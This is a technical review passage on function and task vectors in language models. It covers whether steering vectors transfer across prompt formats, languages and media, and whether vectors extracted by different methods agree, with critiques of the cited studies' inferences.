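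The same shuffling can test whether steering is specific. Let $A(t, u)$ be the accuracy on task $t$ with the vector for task $u$. A researcher calculates the average accuracy with the right vectors, then repeats the calculation many times after randomly reassigning the vectors to tasks:

$$\bar A_{\text{matched}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A(t, t), \qquad \bar A_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A(t, \pi(t))$$

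where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the $N$ tasks. If the matched average exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the effect depends on which vector goes with which task. The test needs enough tasks to be informative. Three tasks allow only six orderings, so the matched one would come out on top by chance one time in six, but six tasks allow 720.

Even this test can miss a vector that induces the wrong task if the researcher looks only at the average. In the months study, any month the model gives is right for exactly one of the 12 shifts. If the model always answers with a month, accuracy over all pairings of vectors and shifts therefore averages 1/12, or 8%. Accuracy averaged 26% when each vector was paired with its own shift, which would probably pass the test easily, although nine of the 12 vectors induced the wrong task. Testing each shift separately would expose those nine. For example,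 the vector for $k = 5$ would do no better at moving a month forward by five than the vectors for other shifts.

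## Does transfer to new prompts and formats show an abstract task representation?

An antonym vector that works only in prompts laid out like the ones it came from may contain little more than a cue about that layout. If the vector also produces antonyms in ordinary sentences, in another language or in multiple-choice questions, the layout can't explain its effect. These prompts share the task, which suggests that the vector represents the task itself, however a prompt presents it.

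A vector that works in new prompts may still be specific to one format, because the generality may lie in the later layers. Suppose a vector encodes "antonyms, in question-and-answer form", and the later layers contain a general procedure for finding antonyms that responds to the task and ignores the format. The vector would then work in any prompt. A vector from multiple-choice prompts could point in a completely different direction and start the same procedure. To find out whether the vector itself is general, researchers also have to compare vectors from different formats.

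### New layouts and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. They then tested the vectors in GPT-J on 20 other templates, such as "input: … output: …" and "x → y".

| Prompts | Accuracy without vector | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original template, zero-shot | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| 20 other templates, zero-shot | 6.2% | 40.0% |
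| Original template, shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| 20 other templates, shuffled labels | 32.3% | 76.2% |

The paper describes the results for the new templates as similar to those for the original, though more variable. The gain from the vector fell from 52 to 34 percentage points on zero-shot prompts and from 52 to 44 on shuffled-label prompts, so most of the gain remained. But this is a mild test, because the templates change only the labels and separators around each word, and the answer is still short and comes straight after the query in every prompt.

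Ordinary sentences are a harder test. Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector at the last token of an unfinished sentence and at every token the model then generated. They counted a completion as correct if the right antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Sentence (x is the query) | Without vector | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
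| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

A cue to answer in one word would not make the model give an antonym instead of a definition. The last sentence is the hardest test because it is a request for a synonym, and the vector overrides that request about half the time. The vector must therefore contribute information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms.

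Todd and colleagues also infer that the task representation from in-context learning resembles one that the model uses when it writes ordinary text. An insertion experiment can't establish this, because it doesn't show the model's activations when it produces an antonym in a sentence without intervention.

### Templates that name the task

Nadaf tested transfer on a larger scale, with 12 tasks, six models and eight templates per task. The templates come in four styles: natural sentences, symbolic notation such as "antonym(empty) =", questions, and formal statements. Each task has 56 ordered pairs of different templates, or 672 per model and 4,032 in all. For each pair, Nadaf extracted a vector with one template, added it to 50 zero-shot prompts in the other, and reported the best accuracy over all layers and strengths.

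These are some of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1:

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46% | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| Country capitals | 8% | 67% | 63% | 84% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83% | 66% | 86% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89% | 79% | 96% |
| Plurals | 45% | 85% | 89% | 88% |

On tasks where steering worked, changing the template reduced performance by only 2 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Transfer between styles was about as good as transfer within a style. Nadaf concludes that the vectors contain an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the style of the prompt.

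This conclusion is too strong, because every template already indicates the task in words. Without a vector, the base Llama model named only 8% of capitals correctly, even with prompts such as "The capital of {X} is" and "What is the capital of {X}?". Five examples raised this to 84%. The model can hardly have needed the examples to identify the task, so they may mainly have made it name a city within the five tokens that Nadaf scored. A vector that supplied only this cue would transfer well among all eight templates. Inserting the plurals vector into the prompts about capitals would test this explanation, since a general cue to answer immediately should raise accuracy there too.

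Nadaf's vectors also worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well from the wording alone, so successful transfer may partly reflect the model's ability to follow the prompt.

Nadaf also examined what predicts transfer. One regression predicts each transfer accuracy from the average for its task, so its $R^2$ is the share of the variation that lies between tasks:

$$R^2_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{variance of the task averages}}{\text{total variance of transfer accuracy}}$$

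This share was 40 to 58%, depending on the model. Adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Once the task is known, the similarity of two vectors therefore barely helps predict whether one can replace the other. This is expected if the objection is right, because very different vectors could start the same procedure. However, the analysis counts each template pair once per layer tested, so much of the variation within a task may come from the choice of layer. That would make any effect of similarity harder to detect.

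Many vectors failed to transfer because they worked poorly even on the template they came from. In the base Llama model, the antonym vector from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" reached only 10% accuracy on its own template, compared with 92% for the one from "Given the word {X}, the antonym is". Across tasks and templates, accuracy on the original template correlated with accuracy on the others at 0.80 to 0.93, though some of this reflects differences in difficulty between tasks.

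### Comparing vectors from different formats

Opiełka and colleagues changed the format much more and compared the vectors directly. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language (usually French), and English multiple-choice questions. In the multiple-choice format, each example lists four words marked (a) to (d), and the answer is a letter. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 prompts for each of four models.

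Function-vector heads were chosen by their average indirect effect over all three formats, and their outputs were summed to give a vector for each prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered all seven concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate group when the answers were words instead of letters.

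Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no shared "antonym" direction that a linear method could find. But near-orthogonality is also compatible with an identical task component in every format. Suppose the vector for task $t$ in format $f$ is

$$v_{t,f} = m_f + s_t$$

where $m_f$ is what the heads contribute to every prompt in that format and $s_t$ is the task signal. Let $m_f$ have length 3 and $s_t$ length 1, and let all the different components be orthogonal. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of $9/10 = 0.90$. The same task in two formats has a similarity of only $1/10 = 0.10$, although $s_t$ is exactly the same in both. These invented lengths reproduce the reported pattern. To test for a shared task signal, researchers could subtract each format's average over all concepts before comparing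 the vectors.

To find heads that represent a concept in the same way across formats, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then measured how well these similarities matched a simple table with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all other pairs:

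$$\text{concept score}(a) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a(x_i), a(x_j)\big),\; \mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the head's output on prompt $i$, $c_i$ is that prompt's concept, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs. The score doesn't use the model's answers. Summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

Concept vectors grouped by concept across formats, but the researchers had selected the heads for this property, so this result is less informative than the difference between the heads the two methods selected. The top five heads by concept score and the top five by causal effect did not overlap in any model, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

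The two properties are somewhat related, however. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 by each score had 28 in common, compared with about ten expected by chance. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the forerunner of this study, found that choosing heads by their causal effect on more varied prompts did not help to locate those with the abstract information.

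### Steering with conflicting examples

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether each kind of vector could steer a model. Each prompt contained three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two English-to-French translations and a query. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the query. They added a vector for the first concept and measured the change in the probability of that concept's answer. For each model, they chose the steering strength and the number of heads based on the average effect of antonym vectors from all three formats.

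The results for the query "salty" are typical. Without a vector, the 70-billion-parameter Llama assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the beginnings of French antonyms | "sweet" (+54) |
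| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Across concepts, function vectors had the largest effects when they came from open-ended English prompts, the format used in the test. Those from the other formats, especially multiple choice, often had weaker effects. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors, but their effects depended less on the prompt format.

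The concept did transfer in the French case, since the function vector still induced antonyms, though it also made the model tend to answer in French. Vectors from Spanish prompts also made French answers more likely, so these vectors may partly encode a general signal to use a foreign language. The multiple-choice result is closer to a failure of transfer, because the vector mainly promoted a symbol from the old format.

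The test is also easier for concept vectors than it looks, because the prompt already contains three antonym pairs and the vector only has to favour one of two tasks that are both present. In prompts without examples, concept vectors had very little effect. Opiełka and colleagues accept that concept vectors seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

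A signal to answer in English could explain some of the concept vectors' success. To test this, the researchers used Spanish antonym pairs followed by Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts favoured the Spanish antonym, so they don't simply promote English. But a signal to stop translating would produce both results. Inserting the concept vector for synonyms into the antonym prompts would help test for such a signal, because it would make the antonym more likely there too.

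### Do causal effect and invariance come apart?

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the components driving in-context learning are largely distinct from those representing concepts independently of format. If so, a vector can be good evidence of what controls the model's behaviour even if it isn't the model's most abstract representation of the task.

To check whether this was only a result of scoring heads within one format, they took each head's average output from one format in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and inserted it into uninformative prompts in another. The table gives the average increase in the probability of the right answer for the most effective head.

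| From | Into | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 41 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 23 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 1 |

None of the top five concept heads was among the five most effective heads in any row, which supports the distinction. But the rise of 23 points shows that outputs from multiple-choice prompts can help with open-ended ones, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. A representation can therefore be specific to one format while its effects partly carry over to another. Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts almost completely failed, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires the model to match a word to a letter.

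The claim that concept heads have little causal effect is weaker. These experiments restored one head at a time, so they could miss heads that work only in combination. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, tested 17 models on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA with B. In all 17, removing heads in order of their concept scores reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The largest difference was 20.7 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for function-vector heads.

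These peaks came after 19.5% and 12.5% of all heads were removed, and sets that large may overlap considerably. The researchers also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, which can disrupt later layers. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the invariant heads have no effect. The heads that rank highest on causal effect usually don't rank highest on invariance, but many heads may have both properties to some degree.

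### New languages, answers and images

Changing the language of a prompt seems to affect function vectors less than changing open-ended questions to multiple-choice ones. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for classifying emotions from prompts in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The vectors pointed in very similar directions and worked in the other languages. The similarity alone is weak evidence of a shared task representation, because Opiełka and colleagues found that even vectors for different tasks are very similar if their prompts have the same format. Interpreting the similarity requires comparing the emotion vectors with vectors for other classification tasks.

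Changing the possible answers is a better test of whether a vector works by promoting a list of words. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from translations from English into a single language. In three multilingual models, these vectors also raised the correct translations into other languages in the ranking of possible next words. Promoting a list of French words could not do this for Spanish or German. The result suggests that a vector labelled "English to French" largely encodes translation in general, which is an abstract task but a broader one than the label implies. A correct translation can rise in the ranking without becoming the model's answer.

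*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) tested whether task vectors transfer between images and text. In one test, the examples were images and the queries were text. The model performed poorly when the prompt contained both, but well when researchers inserted a task vector from the same image examples. On the main tasks, text examples gave better vectors than image examples for both text and image queries. The vectors can therefore work across media, but their quality still depends on how the examples present the task.

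In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) argue instead that models encode the form of the answer. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they replaced the activations at the examples in one task's prompt with those from another task, and counted an answer as transferred if it was correct for the second task. Transfer was 0% between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a full stop added, but 95 to 100% between two versions of sentiment classification with different label words.

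In both comparisons, the two tasks require the same operation, so the experiment can show only whether the form of the answer transferred, not whether the activations encode the operation. The sentiment result fits their account, since the label words transferred. The full-stop result fits less well, because activations that encoded the form of the answer should have added or removed the full stop.

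### How much a transfer test can show

| What changes | What success counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The query only | Memorised answers to particular queries | A format cue, an answer list or a similar task |
| Labels and separators | Dependence on an exact marker such as "A:" | The same explanations |
| The wording, with the task still named | Dependence on one phrase | A cue to answer at once |
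| The format or medium | A cue about the old format | An answer list, or a format-specific vector that starts a general procedure |
| The possible answers | An answer list | A broader task, such as "translate" |
| The task the prompt calls for | A vector that only helps the model follow the prompt | A signal against the competing task, if the prompt also shows the intended one |

The hardest test would combine several of these changes. For example, a researcher could extract an antonym vector from English multiple-choice prompts and insert it into a French sentence that asks for a synonym. If the model gave the French antonym, the format, the answer words and the prompt could not explain that answer.

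If a vector fails to transfer, it is not enough to induce the task in every format, at least at the layers and strengths tested. The vector may still represent the task in its original format, and the model may still use the same information when it works from examples in that format. The model may also have an abstract representation that another method could extract. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not induce tasks in zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3 models. A failure this broad may be due more to the method than to how these models represent tasks.

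A format signal can also hide a successful transfer. When the multiple-choice vector made an opening bracket the most likely token after "salty", it may still have raised the score of "sweet" relative to a synonym such as "briny". Measuring the difference between the two scores would show whether the vector had transferred information about antonyms to the new prompt, even though the model's answer was wrong.

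## Do vectors extracted in different ways agree, and does agreement count as evidence?

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. worked independently, used different methods and reached similar conclusions. This agreement seems to strengthen both findings, because a result found by methods with different assumptions is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. But this holds only if the methods have independent sources of error.

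### Shared errors

Suppose a method reports a task representation in 80% of cases where one exists and in 20% of cases where none does, and both kinds of case are equally common. After one positive report, the probability that a representation exists is 80%. After positive reports from two methods with independent errors, it is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = 94\%$$

Now suppose the false reports mostly have a common cause. In 15% of the cases without a representation, a cue in the prompts misleads both methods. In the other 85%, each method independently goes wrong 5.9% of the time. Each method still has a false-positive rate of 20%, but they are now wrong together in 15.3% of these cases instead of 4%. The probability after two positive reports is

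$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.153} = 81\%$$

so the second method has added one percentage point.

Studies of task vectors share several features that could make different extraction methods agree. Both original studies used GPT-J, short word pairs and tasks such as antonyms and capitals. Both also judged a vector by whether it raised accuracy, and a vector that supplies only the answer format can pass that test however it was extracted.

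Some extraction methods must agree because they are mathematically equivalent. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) point out in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that a linear regression of a model's activations on task labels gives each task's average activation as its coefficient. Agreement between the regression and the averages is therefore not additional evidence that the vectors encode the tasks.

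Agreement can mean three different things, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Kind of agreement | What changes | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The examples and queries | Directions, relative to those of other tasks |
| Between recipes | The extraction method | Effects on the same prompts, and subspaces where a recipe gives several directions |
| Between ways of stating the task | Examples or written instructions | The heads involved, and the effect of exchanging their outputs |

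### What a cosine can show

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes activations as offset from zero in a consistent direction, which gives even vectors for unrelated tasks a high cosine. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than a comparison with random directions would suggest. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time.

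Subtracting this shared part can make a vector work better. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averaged the residual stream for each of six tasks in GPT-J, then subtracted the average activation on general text. The subtraction raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* also centres its vectors before comparing a head's actual and predicted outputs across tokens, because a large common offset would otherwise hide the differences.

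Centring on a few tasks creates a different problem. If $N$ task signals are equally long and orthogonal, subtracting their average gives every pair a cosine of

$$-\frac{1}{N-1}$$

With two tasks, this is −1, so unrelated tasks look like opposites. With 50 tasks, it is only −0.02.

The cosine between two vectors for the same task also has to be compared with the cosines between different tasks. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which studies emotions in a speech model, extracted each emotion's direction twice, once from each half of a group of ten speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between anger and surprise. For sadness, the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.58 higher than the cosine with any other emotion. When the directions came from the same speakers, the shared voices accounted for about a third of the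 apparent similarity between emotions. The equivalent test for task vectors is to extract each task's vector from separate sets of examples and report how much higher the cosine is within a task than between that task and the most similar other one.

Two vectors can have a low cosine and still have similar functions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for personality traits from descriptions, dialogues and narratives. Vectors for the same trait had cosines below 0.5. In the model Apertus 8B, the narrative vectors had an average steering effect of 23.0 on description prompts, close to the description vectors' 25.9. The dialogue vectors transferred less well, with an effect of 5.3 on narrative prompts and 18.6 on dialogue prompts. The effects varied widely between cases, so small differences mean little.

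If a recipe returns several directions, comparing them one by one can be misleading. Suppose one method describes a plane by the directions north and east, and another by north-east and north-west. No direction from one method matches any from the other, but the plane is the same. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model of in-context learning. If the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $\beta_t$ holds the coordinates of task $t$, then for any rotation $R$

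$$(UR)(R^\top \beta_t) = U\beta_t$$

The data can therefore identify the subspace but not its axes. A better measure of agreement between two $r$-dimensional subspaces with orthonormal axes $U$ and $\tilde U$ is the overlap $\lVert U^\top \tilde U \rVert_F^2 / r$, the sum of squared cosines over all pairs of axes, one from each subspace, divided by $r$. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $r/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions. The rotation leaves each task's vector $U\beta_t$ unchanged, so it can't explain a disagreement about that vector.

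### Repeating the same recipe

Hendel and colleagues reasoned that a vector that represents a task should stay stable when the examples and the dummy query change. They tested this with the 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B. In a two-dimensional map, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, and tasks from the same category, such as translation, were near one another. They made the map with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but can distort the distances between clusters. Distances in the original space are better evidence, and they were also smaller between vectors for the same task than between vectors for different tasks.

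This makes it unlikely that the vectors mainly reflect the particular examples or the dummy query. But prompts for the same task also share a type of answer, which could produce the same clusters. All the capitals prompts contain city names, and tasks that translate into English would be neighbours for the same reason. A vector can also be stable without inducing the right task, as with the months vectors in *The Imposters Among Us*.

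*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* found direct evidence that shared answer labels affect how similar vectors are. The study trained a vector five times for each of seven tasks. Vectors for the same task pointed in similar directions, and those for most different tasks were clearly separate. The main exception was SNLI and RTE, two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, which both use the labels "true" and "false". The SNLI vector scored 46.2% on RTE and at most 1.3% on the five other tasks tested.

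The study interprets this as limited generalisation between tasks with the same labels. But 46.2% is no better than guessing between two labels, so the vector may have transferred only the labels. A cluster of similar vectors can therefore represent a set of possible answers, even when it appears to represent a task.

### Comparing recipes

There are other ways to extract vectors besides Todd and colleagues' head-based recipe and Hendel and colleagues' hidden-state recipe. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the in-context vectors of Liu and colleagues as the main direction of the differences between hidden states, across all layers. Liu and colleagues' method passes each example's input and output through the model separately. Learned vectors need not resemble any activation from a prompt with examples.

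A raw cosine between these vectors is hard to interpret. A hidden state contains the current token and everything earlier layers have added, while a function vector contains only a few heads' outputs. It is more informative to compare what the vectors do, and in more than one setting. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* compared three recipes in Llama 3.1 8B at the middle layer, averaging over its seven tasks:

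| Where the vector goes | Hidden-state vector | Head-based vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, no examples | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Last five tokens, no examples | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, with eight examples | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The two extracted vectors look interchangeable in the first row, but their accuracy differs by 14 and 19 points in the other rows. Part of this difference probably arises because the hidden-state vector replaced the existing state, while the head-based vector was added to it. Equal accuracy in one test is still weak evidence that two vectors contain the same thing. The learned vector's higher accuracy also doesn't show that it is a better copy of the model's own representation, because its training rewards only correct answers.

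*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* compared where in a prompt function vectors and task vectors form. Both mostly worked only when extracted from the colon before an answer. When a task combined independent subtasks, both captured only a limited part of it. The study concludes that the two extraction methods produce similar representations. The agreement about the colon is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model predicts the answer there, and many kinds of information useful for the answer would be strongest at that point.

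Agreement is more convincing when one extraction method avoids a likely source of error in the other. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* chose heads in Gemma 2 and GPT-J without using the right answers, and the resulting vectors transferred about as well as those from heads chosen by causal effect. Circular selection is therefore unlikely to explain the success of function vectors. A format cue could still explain it, because both methods use the same kind of prompt.

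Yan and colleagues could check several recipes against a known answer, because they trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Each process was a "task" with its own probabilities for the next symbol. The researchers set the task part of the model's state to a chosen mixture of tasks and measured how far its predictions were from the correct mixture, using KL divergence:

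| Source of the vectors | Task labels used? | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation for each task | Yes | 0.231 | 0.062 |
| Main directions of variation, after accounting for the current symbol | No | 0.232 | 0.063 |
| Main directions of variation, without doing so | No | 0.233 | 0.093 |
| Random vectors of the same length | No | 0.231 | 0.223 |

The second row is good evidence that the averages reflect real structure in the activations, because that method found the tasks without labels showing which task each sequence came from. The comparison with random vectors also matters, because a high rate of agreement can be close to chance. In a separate test, random vectors picked out the most probable task at 72% of positions.

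This result depends on the activations being roughly a sum of a task part and a part for the current symbol, so that the different extraction methods estimate the same thing. When Yan and colleagues used sequences with a hidden pattern of brackets, which no short summary can capture, the activations no longer had this structure. Nobody knows in advance whether the activations of a large language model will have it.

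### Instructions and examples

A prompt can state the antonym task through example word pairs or through an instruction such as "Create an opposing term". If both produce the same vector through the same heads, the vector is less likely to depend on a feature of one kind of prompt. Davidson and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks. They had a large Llama model write up to about 200 short and 200 longer instructions per task, then used the five that worked best for each model. They built vectors from the top 20 heads for both instructions and examples, following Todd and colleagues' procedure.

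Instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from under 20% to over 50% in the best models. They were more effective in models trained to follow instructions. They had much less effect in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at least at the fixed layer the study used.

Prompts with examples and prompts with instructions mostly led to different heads. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This is still at least ten times the overlap expected by chance. The models have 672 and 1,024 heads, so two random lists would share about 0.6 and 0.4 heads on average. The cut-off at 20 matters more for instructions, whose effects are spread over more heads. In the four main models, the top 20 heads for examples had average scores two to five times as high as those for instructions.

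For each head on both lists, the researchers compared its average outputs for the two kinds of prompt. Outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples, and the similarity was higher in later layers.

They then added both vectors together. In three of the four main models, this worked better than either vector alone, which suggests that the vectors carry complementary information. As a control, they added the same vector twice, which worked about as well in some models and tests, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. The control isn't exact, because adding a vector to itself doubles its length, while adding two orthogonal vectors of equal length multiplies it by only about 1.4. Comparing the two sums at equal length would separate the effect of the vectors' content from the effect of strength. The advantage of using both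 vectors was clearer when they chose the best layers.

The researchers also built mixed vectors, using the heads from one kind of prompt and the average outputs from the other. All of these gave lower accuracy than the ordinary vectors. In most tests, accuracy fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than when the two were swapped. Vectors from unrelated heads, or from the lowest-scoring heads, did no better than no vector, so an arbitrary set of heads would not have produced this result.

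Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, whereas example heads are less useful for instructions. They support this with the heads' average effects on the right answer's probability, shown here in percentage points for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B:

| Heads chosen using | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
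| Examples | 2.56 | 0.27 |
| Instructions | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Instruction heads have a larger effect with examples (0.41) than example heads have with instructions (0.27), but effects are larger with examples in general. As a share of the effect that the best heads achieve for each kind of prompt, instruction heads reach 16% with examples (0.41 of 2.56), while example heads reach 37% with instructions (0.27 of 0.72). The asymmetry reverses in this way in all four main models. The mixed vectors could also differ because averages from examples carry a stronger signal, whichever heads supply them. The evidence for partial overlap is therefore better than the evidence for its direction.

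Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models and added them to the base versions. This raised accuracy substantially in three base models, nearly to the level of the tuned versions. The later layers of a base model can therefore respond to a signal that the model produces less effectively on its own. This is another reason not to conclude that a model normally uses a vector just because steering with it works.

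Davidson and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions activate partly overlapping mechanisms but don't produce a common task representation "through function vectors". They acknowledge that other methods might find one. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar dependence on format even when every prompt used examples.

### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of head and found much more overlap. They used the logit lens to convert each head's output into words and kept the heads whose words described the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B gave "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals. For a task about products and their makers, the same head gave "companies". Across 17 tasks, example prompts and instruction prompts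 shared an average of 73% of these heads.

The 73% overlap partly results from how the heads were selected, because a head had to produce words from the same list to count in either case. The instruction in the example also contains the word "city", which a head could copy, but copying doesn't explain the result for the list of countries and capitals.

The exchange test gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from each kind of prompt and inserted them into bare queries such as "Japan:". Outputs from examples and from several differently worded instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads therefore transfer information that distinguishes related tasks, however the prompt stated the task. The inserted outputs recovered about 10% to 90% of the model's performance,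 depending on the task.

These results don't contradict those of Davidson and colleagues, because the heads that name the task are a distinct group from the function-vector heads. A model may represent a task the same way for examples and instructions in some heads but differently in others. Whether vectors from examples and instructions agree therefore depends on how the researcher chose the heads.

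### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector. For a small change, the effect of adding $v$ on the model's output scores $o$ is approximately

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each score to each number in the activation $h$. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the sum of the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0) all raise that sum by 1, although the first has a cosine of 0 with the second and −0.45 with the third.

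The argument is sound but limited. In a real model, $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ would need to have no effect on any prompt. A model also has many more possible words than dimensions, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. Directions with very little effect are more plausible.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and formality, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added a random orthogonal direction to each vector and used classifiers to rate the resulting texts. They measured the difference in ratings by Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random directions, $d$ averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

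This is a weak test because the random direction had a length of only 1. If the original vector had a length of 10, the sum would have a cosine of 0.995 with it, so we would expect similar behaviour. In a separate test, the added direction was as long as the original vector and moved the output scores 54 to 105% as far as the steering vector did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that adding the orthogonal direction changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the vector with a random one. But the expected ratio is about 0.71 even if the model is equally sensitive to every direction, because adding an orthogonal vector of length $L$ moves the activation by $L$, while swapping one vector of that length for another at right angles moves it by $\sqrt{2}L$. The five Qwen ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73, and only some of the Llama ratios are clearly lower.

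They also compared vectors extracted in two ways, as the average difference between contrasting prompts and as the main direction of variation. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the behavioural differences stayed below 0.27. This comparison is closer to the one needed for task vectors. But two vectors also produce similar texts if neither has much effect, so each needs to be compared with no steering. The case with a cosine of −0.54 is particularly suspicious because the vectors point in partly opposite directions. If they were equally long and the model responded linearly, they could have the same effect only if the part of the second vector at right angles to the first had about 1.8 times the first vector's effect per unit of length.

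*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) provides better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. It tests vectors that steer models towards more faithful written reasoning. In three models, vectors trained by optimisation had absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.04 with vectors based on average differences, but had comparable effects on behaviour. Even two methods based on averages produced vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.80 in one model and −0.01 in another.

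If many vectors can produce the same behaviour, a low cosine similarity between two vectors extracted for the antonym task is not evidence that they encode different tasks. Two vectors that both produce antonyms also need not contain the same information. Agreement in direction is then more informative, because the extraction methods could have produced working vectors that pointed in different directions. But two vectors computed by averaging the same activations may point in similar directions because they share something that has no effect on the task.

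A researcher can test this by removing the shared part. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 from one recipe, the other recipe's vector without it is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took steering vectors averaged over both prompts and answers, and removed from them the main direction of the differences between positive and negative prompts, measured at the point where the answer begins. Steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, so the part shared by the two extraction methods contributed to the effect. To run the same test on a task vector, researchers should restore the vector's original length after the removal. For comparison, they should also remove a direction it shares with the vector for a related task. If removing what two antonym vectors share stops the model from giving antonyms, but removing what they share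 with a synonym vector does not, the antonym vectors have more in common than the format.

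## Can a patched subspace give the right answer by a route the model does not use?

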